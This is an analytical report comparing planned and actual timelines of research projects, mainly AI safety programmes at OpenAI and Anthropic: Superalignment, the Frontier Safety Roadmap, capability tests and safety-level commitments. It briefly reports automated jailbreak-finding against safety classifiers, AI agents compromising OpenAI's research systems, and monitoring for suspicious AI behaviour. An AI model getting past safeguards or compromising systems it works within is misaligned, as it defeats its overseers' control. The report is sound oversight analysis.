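Finishing an instrument doesn't guarantee the discovery it was built for. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to produce fusion. Its builders finished it in 2009, and scientists then tried to get more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered, but their campaign ended in 2012 without success. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the facility reached that goal in 2022, 13 years after it was built.

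The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA, finished early. It began in 1990 and was expected to finish in 2005. Unexpectedly fast progress led its planners to revise their first five-year plan in 1993 (US Department of Energy, *Research Goals*). *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998) then moved the finish to the end of 2003. Francis Collins, who led the American effort, called the new goals "ambitious, even audacious" (National Human Genome Research Institute [NHGRI] press release, 1998). The project announced its completion in April 2003, ahead of the revised date (NHGRI, *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project*, 2003). Its schedule ratio against the original 15-year plan was about 0.85.

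Automated sequencing machines improved quickly during the project, and from 1998 a private company, Celera, was racing to sequence the genome first. It also helped that sequencing repeats the same operation an enormous number of times, so a faster machine speeds up most of the job and managers can easily measure how much is left.

The project also had a definition of "finished" that it could meet. In 2003, NHGRI defined it as no more than one error in 10,000 bases, with a small number of short gaps, and acknowledged that some regions were difficult or impossible to sequence with the technology of the time. BioWorld reported that the result covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes. Another group published the first gapless human genome in 2022. If "the complete sequence" is taken literally, the work took 32 years from 1990, a schedule ratio of 2.1.

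The Human Brain Project finished on time but changed its goal. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who proposed it, said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Union funded the project from 2013 to 2023. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and after a review the project shifted towards building databases, software and computing services for brain researchers. It produced a research platform called EBRAINS, but not a simulation of a whole human brain. A database of project end dates would give it a schedule ratio of 1.0, although nobody has yet reached Markram's goal.

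### How unfinished projects distort the average

Research produces many censored cases, which are projects whose full duration is unknown because they are still running or their sponsors cancelled them. A late railway can usually be finished with more money, since engineers know how to lay track, but money can't guarantee the answer to a research question. Research grants also tend to run for a fixed term, so a programme may close on its planned date whether or not it has found anything.

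Leaving out unfinished projects makes research look quicker than it is. Suppose ten teams start projects on the same day, each with a 12-month plan, and a funder checks on them after 36 months. Six have finished, after 12, 14, 18, 20, 26 and 30 months. The other four are still working and will finish after 40, 50, 60 and 90 months. The funder would calculate an average of 20 months from the finished projects, when the average for all ten will be 36.

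| How the funder calculates the average | Average duration | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the six finished projects | 20 months | 1.7 |
| Counts the four unfinished projects as 36 months each | 26 months | 2.2 |
| Waits until all ten have finished | 36 months | 3.0 |

The first method is the most natural, and it underestimates the time the projects need by almost half. The second method's estimate is still too low, but the funder can safely treat it as a minimum.

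Percentiles are more robust than averages, as long as unfinished projects are counted. Five of the ten teams finished within 26 months, so P50 is month 26 however long the four unfinished teams take. Counting only the six finished teams would put P50 at month 18. P80 is beyond month 36, but the funder can't yet tell how far beyond.

Real projects start at different times, so some are unfinished only because they are new. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical statistics, allows for this by counting each project only for as long as anyone has observed it. Whenever a project finishes, the estimated share still unfinished shrinks according to the number n that were running just before:

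new share = old share × (n − 1)/n

In a hypothetical set of five projects, three finished after 10, 18 and 30 months, and two are still running at 12 and 20 months. One of the five finishes at month 10, which leaves 4/5, or 80%, unfinished. Only three projects remain in the count at month 18, because the one at 12 months has not yet run that long. One of those three finishes, so the unfinished share falls to 80% × 2/3, or about 53%. More than half the projects therefore need longer than 18 months, and P50 is month 30. Counting only the three finished projects would put P50 at month 18.

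The method assumes that projects leave the count for reasons unrelated to their progress. That is reasonable for projects that started recently, but not for cancelled ones, because sponsors are more likely to cancel a project that is going badly. It's safer to treat cancelled projects as never finishing, like the abandoned textbooks in Fox's record.

Some research goals, such as commercial fusion power, have never been reached, so forecasts can't be checked against completed cases. At least 45 companies are trying to develop commercial fusion power, according to the Congressional Research Service. In an industry survey that it cites, 70% of companies expected fusion to supply electricity to the grid by the end of 2035, and 89% by the end of the 2030s. The companies need investors, so they have a reason to name early dates. GAO noted in 2007 that the United States had already spent more than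 50 years trying to develop fusion energy. That is only a lower limit on how long it takes, but forecasters should still use it.

The expected remaining wait for a research result can also grow the longer a problem goes unsolved. Suppose half of all research problems are easy, with a 50% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. An easy problem takes two years on average and a hard one takes 20, so the expected wait for a problem picked at random is 11 years. If it is still unsolved after three years, the chance that it is hard has risen from 50% to about 87%, and the expected further wait is almost 18 years. Building work differs because each completed stretch of track leaves less to do, although the record of badly delayed IT projects shows that the expected time remaining can grow in project work too.

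### What carries over from construction

Projects to build scientific instruments also tend to run late, and safety work that resembles them, such as writing software to run a set of tests, probably does too. The size of the typical delay is less certain. GAO reports NASA's delays in months and years, not as a share of planned time, so its totals can't confirm that instruments take the same 20% to 50% longer than planned. Parts that nobody has made before are the most likely to cause trouble. Repeated steps get faster with practice, so a team that has built three test suites has more reason to trust its date for the fourth.

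People also set optimistic dates for intellectual work, as the thesis students and Kahneman's textbook team did. But a student can nearly always hand in an acceptable thesis, while a group trying to detect deception in AI systems may find no method that works.

The construction record is therefore a poor guide to finish dates for open research questions. Multiplying a two-year plan by 1.4 gives just under three years, but that estimate holds only if the project succeeds. A forecaster should first estimate the chance that the team will ever answer the question, then how long success would take. If past teams succeeded 60% of the time, the forecast should spread a 60% probability across possible finish dates and leave 40% for never finishing. It should also allow for an early finish, since better tools, including AI systems that do research themselves, could speed up the work as sequencing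 machines did for the genome.

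## Have AI safety research programmes met their own dates?

AI companies have met most of their small, well-defined safety goals on time but have not yet met a large one. The public record is short and comes mainly from two companies. OpenAI disbanded the team behind its most ambitious safety goal after ten months. Anthropic has kept a public list of dated safety goals since February 2026 and had closed seven of them by late November.

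The table shows where these goals stood in late November 2026. A schedule ratio below 1 means the company finished early. The last two rows are goals for making AI more capable, included for comparison.

| Goal | Set | Target | Outcome | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the control of AI much smarter than people | July 2023 | July 2027 | Team disbanded in May 2024 | none (cancelled) |
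| Anthropic: detect most problems by looking inside a model | April 2025 | "by 2027" | Open | none yet |
| Anthropic: report on data retention | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March | 0.93 |
| Anthropic: choose long-shot security projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Finished by 2 April | about 1.0 |
| Anthropic: inventory for a highly secure research environment | 2 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Finished 30 September | 4.2 |
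| Anthropic: prototype for checking which model produced an output | 2 April 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | Finished 30 September | 1.0 |
| Anthropic: policy proposals | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Public by 11 June | 0.85 at most |
| Anthropic: hold Claude to its written constitution | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | Partly met, retired 19 October | none |
| Anthropic: automate the search for ways round safeguards | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Finished 6 October | 0.72 |
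| Anthropic: automate investigations of attacks | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Open | none yet |
| Anthropic: monitor all internal AI development | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Open | none yet |
| Anthropic: raise security across the company | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Open | none yet |
| Anthropic: policy proposal on outside evaluators | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | Open | none yet |
| Anthropic: policy framework on the pace of AI development | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2027 | Open | none yet |
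| OpenAI: automated research intern | Oct 2025 | Sept 2026 | Announced as reached on 6 September | about 1.0 |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Oct 2025 | March 2028 | Open | none yet |

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. They called this "an incredibly ambitious goal". They planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check that it was trustworthy, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. They would count the problem as solved only if their evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community.

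The company also promised the work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Six anonymous sources told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never got close to that. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. According to one source, nobody had defined the pledge, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

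The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and gave its members other work. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

This programme was cancelled ten months into a planned 48. A database that held only its start and end dates would give an actual-to-planned ratio of 0.2, as if the team had finished more than three years early. We also can't infer from the cancellation that the problem needs more than four years, because the team lost its leaders and lacked compute long before the time was up. The programme resembles the "starved" public-sector IT projects that lost most of their budgets. It is better evidence that a company may stop supporting a long safety programme, a risk that a forecaster has to estimate separately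 from how long the research would take.

Someone else could still solve the problem by July 2027. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that the company did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. OpenAI now aims to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could work on alignment as well as on other research. A similar researcher was only the first step of the 2023 plan. If OpenAI meets its new date, that step will have taken 56 months, eight more than Sutskever and Leike allowed for the whole problem. The later steps might then go quickly, since the automated researcher would do much of the work.

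### Anthropic's interpretability goal

Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside an AI model, instead of judging the model only by its behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

The goal is loosely worded. "By 2027" could mean the start of that year, 20 months after the essay, or the end of it, 32 months after. A finish in December 2027 would have a schedule ratio of 1.6 on the first reading and 1.0 on the second. "Most" is even harder to assess, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model. Researchers can get round this by planting flaws. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team gave a model a flaw and several other teams had to work out what was wrong.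 More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A detection rate over many planted flaws would be a workable test of the 2027 goal, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

In the same essay, Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), researchers could depend on interpretability to find faults even in highly advanced systems. He called this a true "MRI for AI". This may be a more demanding standard than the 2027 goal, but the two sound similar. If they are roughly the same, Amodei set a target at least two years earlier than the dates he was willing to bet on. The 2027 date is therefore best read as a target rather than a P50.

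Anthropic has made progress since then, but it is hard to measure. When Amodei wrote, the company had identified over 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that by October 2026 all the company's recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models, included interpretability evidence, but the entry gives no detection rate. Earlier that year, the company had set itself the easier goal of having interpretability add something useful to what behavioural tests reveal. It was only moderately confident of meeting that goal, and warned that analysing a new model might take until after its release. Using interpretability in every assessment does not show that it catches most problems, so success by 1 January 2027 looks unlikely, though success by the end of 2027 is harder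 to predict.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic introduced its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped an earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company will openly grade itself against the Roadmap's public goals, but that these are "not hard commitments". The company's risk reports, published every three to six months, must also discuss any goals it missed.

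Anthropic archives each goal with its original wording and date, so an outsider can measure delay from the first date even if the company later moves it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, and points out that Anthropic can change it at any time. If the goals bind nobody, that matters more to people who rely on them than it does for measuring delay. When the Roadmap was new, thezvi listed six of its target dates, and all six match the company's later records.

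Anthropic had two short tasks due by 1 April. The first was to finish an internal report on agreements under which it retains none of some customers' data, which makes misuse harder to detect. It finished the report on 29 March, after 38 of the planned 41 days. It had also promised either to set a follow-up goal by 11 May or to announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not, because other internal processes would keep the work moving. The second task was to choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects. Anthropic records only that it had begun two "by April 2nd", so it was either on time or a day late.

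**Policy proposals.** Anthropic promised to share a set of policy proposals by 1 July, and it counts its Advanced AI Framework as meeting this goal. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as a roadmap that runs from transparency and independent evaluation to government authority to block dangerous deployments. The company logged the goal as complete on 8 July, a week after the target, which would give a ratio of 1.05. But The American Bazaar (2026) reported on the framework on 11 June, so the true ratio is at most 0.85. Someone building a reference class from the company's log alone would wrongly count this goal as late.

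**Automated red-teaming.** Red-teaming a system means attacking it yourself to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, to stop people getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Through a bug bounty, it also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past those safeguards. It aimed to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined.

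Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that had run between 20 April and 11 September 2026, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Across the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic dates completion to 6 October, after 229 of the planned 316 days.

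This is the strongest result in the ledger, with two reservations. First, the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only classifiers for biological ones. Second, beating the best submission on each question is not quite the same as beating everything the participants found collectively. Anthropic judged that its own findings were more substantial overall, and in October it still planned to publish a fuller account. The Human Genome Project also finished early, and in both cases a machine took over a task that people had to repeat many times.

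One of the two moonshot projects, the secure research environment, was to explore what Anthropic's work would look like under extreme security, including isolated networks and matching physical controls. On 2 April the company set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase, an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September. The company was putting the staff and resources into a broader security goal instead, and had become sceptical after early discussions that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two.

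Anthropic finished on 30 September, taking 181 days instead of the planned 43. Against the revised plan of 5 May, it finished exactly on time, so the ratio of actual to planned time is 4.2 or 1.0 depending on the baseline. The scope also changed. The company went beyond an inventory by building prototype environments to measure how much the extra security would reduce productivity, but it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls". It judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components".

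A ratio of 4.2 would be extreme for a railway, but here the delay was only 138 days, which on a four-year plan would give a ratio of about 1.1. Most of the delay also seems to have come from a decision to do something else first, not from a bad estimate of the work. The cause makes no difference to someone who needs the inventory, but it matters to a forecaster, because a study of how long inventories take would miss the main risk, that managers will move staff to more urgent work.

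**Checking which model produced an output.** The other moonshot project was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to sign a model's outputs so that anyone could tell which model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) had produced them. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model. Anthropic had its prototype by the target date of 30 September and also began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one harmless fault. It now calls the work "inference verification", saying the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The new name slightly loosens the goal, but Anthropic did produce the working prototype it had promised.

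Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution that sets out how the model should behave. The company's goal for 1 October was to keep the public version current, check a representative sample of training data against it, and assess each important new model for misaligned behaviour. It also promised to test its assessment methods thoroughly, probably by trying them on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

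On 19 October it retired the goal "in its current form". It had kept the constitution up to date and reported an alignment assessment for every model it assessed. It had also run the check on training data, but stopped running it routinely after finding nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". This is a case of descoping. There may be good reasons to drop a check that finds nothing, but thorough testing is how one would learn whether the assessments can be trusted.

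Anthropic had also changed the wording in July. In February, it promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the July wording, which Anthropic called a clarification, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text, which could be later. With the goal retired, the Roadmap has no alignment goal with a fixed date.

Five goals remain open on the Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) did not update between 19 October and 24 November. Two are due on 1 January 2027: a system that investigates cyber attacks with little or no human help, and central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats and suspicious behaviour. A third, due on 1 July 2027, is to achieve "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements. In October Anthropic added datacentre security and platform security to that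 list without moving the date.

The last two goals are policy papers, one about how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies and one about controls on the pace of AI development. Anthropic will meet the second goal if it publishes either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it can hardly fail except by missing the date. The two engineering goals due on 1 January will be more informative. That date also matters to Anthropic because it thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of the Roadmap by then.

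### Did Anthropic know which goals were safe?

For some tasks Anthropic stated its confidence in advance, which allows a rough check of its judgement.

| Task | Confidence in February 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data retention report | high | 3 days early |
| Choosing security projects | high | on time or a day late |
| Alignment assessments, apart from interpretability | high | done, with less testing than intended |
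| Interpretability in alignment assessments | moderate | in all recent system cards |
| Updating the constitution and checking training data | moderate | constitution current; data checks done, then dropped |
| Automated red-teaming | moderate | 87 days early |

Anthropic did no better where it was more confident. It fell short most clearly in testing its assessment methods, which seems to be part of the work in which it had high confidence. Its best result came on a task it had called "a research problem" whose progress "may be hard to predict". It gave no confidence level for the inventory, the one goal that ran far over its date.

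Six tasks are far too few to show that the company's confidence was misplaced. If "high" meant a 90% chance of success and "moderate" meant 60%, it would take about 30 tasks at each level to tell the two apart reliably. The record would also be easier to score if the company gave percentages, since readers could compare the share of goals it met with the share it expected to meet.

### OpenAI's research intern

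Safety programmes can be compared with OpenAI's goals for automating research, which the company treats as central. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes him as saying that these goals had been the "core thrust of our research program".

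On 6 September 2026, about 11 months after Altman's statement, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first goal. It did so despite a two-week pause in part of its model training that summer, after the discovery that AI agents had compromised its research systems. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days.

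Much of the post's evidence is about how heavily researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work researchers hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figures on success are more relevant. Agents succeeded at researchers' tasks more often in July than in January, at several levels of difficulty. But somebody had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

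That is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction. If the goal had been a system that works alone for several days, the same figures would look more like partial success. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) complains that OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result itself. The complaint is fair, and it applies to most of the Roadmap too.

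The contrast with Superalignment is partly one of resources. OpenAI gave its researchers large and growing amounts of compute for agents and experiments, but its managers turned down the safety team's requests. The capability goal was also much easier to specify than the safety goal. With only one case of each, we can't separate these two explanations or conclude that companies generally meet capability goals more punctually than safety goals.

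### What a small, self-graded record can show

Anthropic met five of its seven closed goals on time, if choosing the security projects counts as on time. If the goals were independent and equally likely to be met on time, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 29% to 96%, which is too wide to show whether Anthropic usually meets its dates.

The record is still somewhat better than one would expect from the planning fallacy. Only 29.7% of the thesis students described earlier finished by the date they had predicted, and a company with the same success rate would have about a 3% chance of meeting at least five goals out of seven. This result is fragile, because if the choice of projects was a day late, the score drops to four out of seven, and the chance of doing at least that well is about 12%. Anthropic looks more like the students with an outside deadline, 80.6% of whom met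 it. Publishing a date may have had a similar effect to an outside deadline, or the company may have picked dates it could meet.

The average delay depends almost entirely on one goal, the inventory. Across the six goals with a schedule ratio, the mean ratio is about 1.5 and the median is just under 1.0. Without the inventory, the mean falls to 0.9. The costs of large IT projects follow a similar pattern, but six goals are too few to show whether Anthropic's delays have a fat tail.

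Counting only finished goals also makes the company's record look better than it is. The funder who averaged only the projects that had ended made the same mistake. On 19 February the company set three goals for 1 January 2027. It has finished one, automated red-teaming, with a ratio of 0.72. The other two were still open on 24 November, so their ratios will be at least 0.88 and could be much higher.

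The grading is an even weaker point. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so "will effectively be grading its own homework". They still think the Roadmap adds significant value, because it makes the company's plans and progress easier to assess. Anyone can read the constitution and the policy framework, but outsiders have only the company's summaries of the internal data retention report, inventory and red-teaming comparison. Those summaries deserve some credit because they include unflattering details, such as the missing physical controls and the reduced testing. But the company's verdicts are more favourable than the details, since it calls a goal that lost a component "broadly achieved" and one that was partly missed "retired".

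The main limitation of the record is its choice of goals. Four of the seven closed goals required only a document or a decision, and none of the seven had a plan longer than 316 days. They suggest that a well-funded company can usually be trusted to meet its date for a short, clearly specified safety task, unless something more urgent comes up, but they are almost no guide to multi-year research. The ledger contains two multi-year safety goals. One lost its team after ten months and the other is still open, so the ledger has no schedule ratio for long-term safety research.

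## Have tests of dangerous AI capabilities been ready when planned?

Anthropic's testing regime has the longest public record. The company had its safeguards ready roughly on time, but not the tests it needed to determine when a model required stronger safeguards. Outside checks have sometimes come only after the release they might have held back.

A testing regime needs four things before it can hold back a release. It needs a threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It also needs a test of whether a model has crossed that threshold, safeguards that the company must have in place if it has, and someone who doesn't gain from the release to check the result.

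Deadlines for these tests usually depend on an event rather than a calendar date. A company promises to have a test ready before it trains a certain kind of model, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. Suppose a team plans to spend 12 months building a test for a model it expects in 18 months. If the work takes 15 months, the schedule ratio is 1.25, but the test is still ready in time. If the model arrives in month 10, the test will be two months late even if the team keeps to its plan.

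### Anthropic's promise to stay one level ahead

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

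Anthropic chose to define its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in stages, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two".

That forecast was good. In May 2025, 20 months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule out that it did. The protections were ready on launch day because Anthropic had decided, after launching its previous model, to prepare them early.

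Anthropic's safeguards were narrower than they might have been. At first its classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. On 14 May, shortly before the release, the company also removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, having previously explicitly excluded only those working under pressure from a state. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not employees stealing the model. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet on time.

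The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the protections also had an eleven-month gap after launch, and that Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026.

The promised ASL-4 tests were not ready. Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. It explained in its changelog that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the company would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

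Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change when Opus 4 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later pointed out that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered the tests for detecting when a model reached them, which were still missing. Anthropic arguably never broke its word, since it hadn't concluded that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model, but the tests would have been most useful while it was unsure how dangerous the model was.

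Anthropic had missed a much smaller deadline in 2024. Its policy required a round of tests every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months so that teams would not have to rush. In the same review, Anthropic admitted a more serious problem that a few more days would not have fixed. The tests should have included a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in one domain Anthropic had not designed them to establish that margin, and its methods could not predict it with confidence.

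### Why more work did not settle the question

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In February 2026 he gave his account of what had gone wrong. He has an interest in defending the new policy, but in much of the account he admits errors.

Karnofsky thinks that he and others overestimated how clearly tests would show whether a model was dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its model was unlikely to help people build weapons. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original plan assumed that a model would cross a recognisable line early enough for the company to act and clearly enough to persuade governments. Karnofsky now expects a long period in which nobody can make a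 convincing case either way.

He didn't name the trial, but another paper from that month shows how a large study can leave the question unanswered. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading large language models (LLMs) without the usual safety filters, and half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

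So few people in either group succeeded that the trial can't rule out a benefit from AI. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. A separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, which was also far too high. At the success rate the team saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a 90% chance would take roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had. When the team pooled results from all the tasks, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

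The choice of test matters too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices working on computers instead of at a laboratory bench, found that AI helped them substantially. This result deserves more weight than the laboratory trial if the main obstacle to making a weapon is knowledge, and less if it is practical skill.

Realistic tests are also slow. The paper by Hong and colleagues appeared almost eight months after the first laboratory session. The participants had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a quicker test, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A company can easily finish such a test before a release, but a written plan doesn't show whether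 its author could do the laboratory work.

Anthropic's threshold refers to models that can "significantly" help people with basic technical training, but researchers have not agreed on how much help is significant. A larger or faster trial would not resolve this. Even if everyone accepted that a model makes success exactly 1.4 times as likely, they could still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

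Anthropic has had similar trouble with thresholds for AI that automates research. In February 2026, the company judged that Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Later that month, it replaced this threshold with a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that the new threshold could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Five weeks after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

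Security was a different problem because the goal was fairly clear but very hard to reach. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the next level. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He says the goals were based on what would make the risk low, not what a company could achieve. The goals also put pressure on staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, since admitting that it had could be very damaging.

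The table separates these problems by whether extra time would have solved them.

| Shortfall | Cause | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days late | The work took longer than planned | Yes, a few days |
| The laboratory trial gave no clear answer | Too few people succeeded | Partly, if it paid for a much larger trial |
| No reliable margin for a sixfold scale-up | Nobody had a method for predicting it | Only if someone found a method |
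| No agreement on what counts as "significant" help | The goal was ill-defined | No, someone has to choose a definition |
| No protection against state-backed thieves | The work was too large for the time available | Yes, but possibly years |

Past overruns can help a planner estimate the first delay and perhaps the last, but not when a test will finish if nobody has set its passing mark. Adding 40% to the schedule of such a test would only give the team more time to collect ambiguous results.

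### What replaced the promise

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the general promise to pause. It took effect on 24 February 2026, a year after Karnofsky began pushing for the change. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company turned its requirements for keeping risks low into recommendations for the whole industry, but still promised to delay development if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its close rivals had stronger protections.

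The company itself promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections and to publish the Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The Risk Reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it has decided to continue.

The critic thezvi's strongest objection is that the new policy has no step a model must pass before release. The industry recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. The promise to pause had also been central to how the company presented the old policy. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement supporting British government proposals, called the promise perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

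Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to really pause, and the old policy had an escape clause for cases in which competitors were less careful. They also note that the company had never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards. They think being honest about this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not carry out. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

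The evidence supports the defenders' view that Anthropic was not going to have the next tests and safeguards ready in time. But the critics are right that the company dealt with this mainly by removing the deadline. Missing safeguards were supposed to stop a release under the old policy, while the new one usually lets the company describe the weakness in a Risk Report and continue.

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, within the six months allowed after its first, so it kept to its timetable. But the company can release a model before the next report is due, so a reference class that counted these reports as completed tests would make testing look easier to schedule than it is.

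### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set out what level of risk would be intolerable and how the companies would stay below it.

Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks of this kind by March 2026, including Anthropic, which had one before Seoul. More than a year after the deadline, then, at least four of the original sixteen companies still hadn't published one. Others may also have missed the deadline, since some of the twelve could have published late.

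A success rate of at most 75% is modest, given that the companies only had to publish a document. A company can also have a framework without having good tests. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies in July 2025, Anthropic was the only one for which it listed a trial of how much AI helps people acquire bioweapons. Obsolete notes that Google DeepMind published the safety report for its flagship model weeks late that spring, and cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Shorter tests help a company keep its release date but may miss problems that longer ones would find.

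### Outside evaluators

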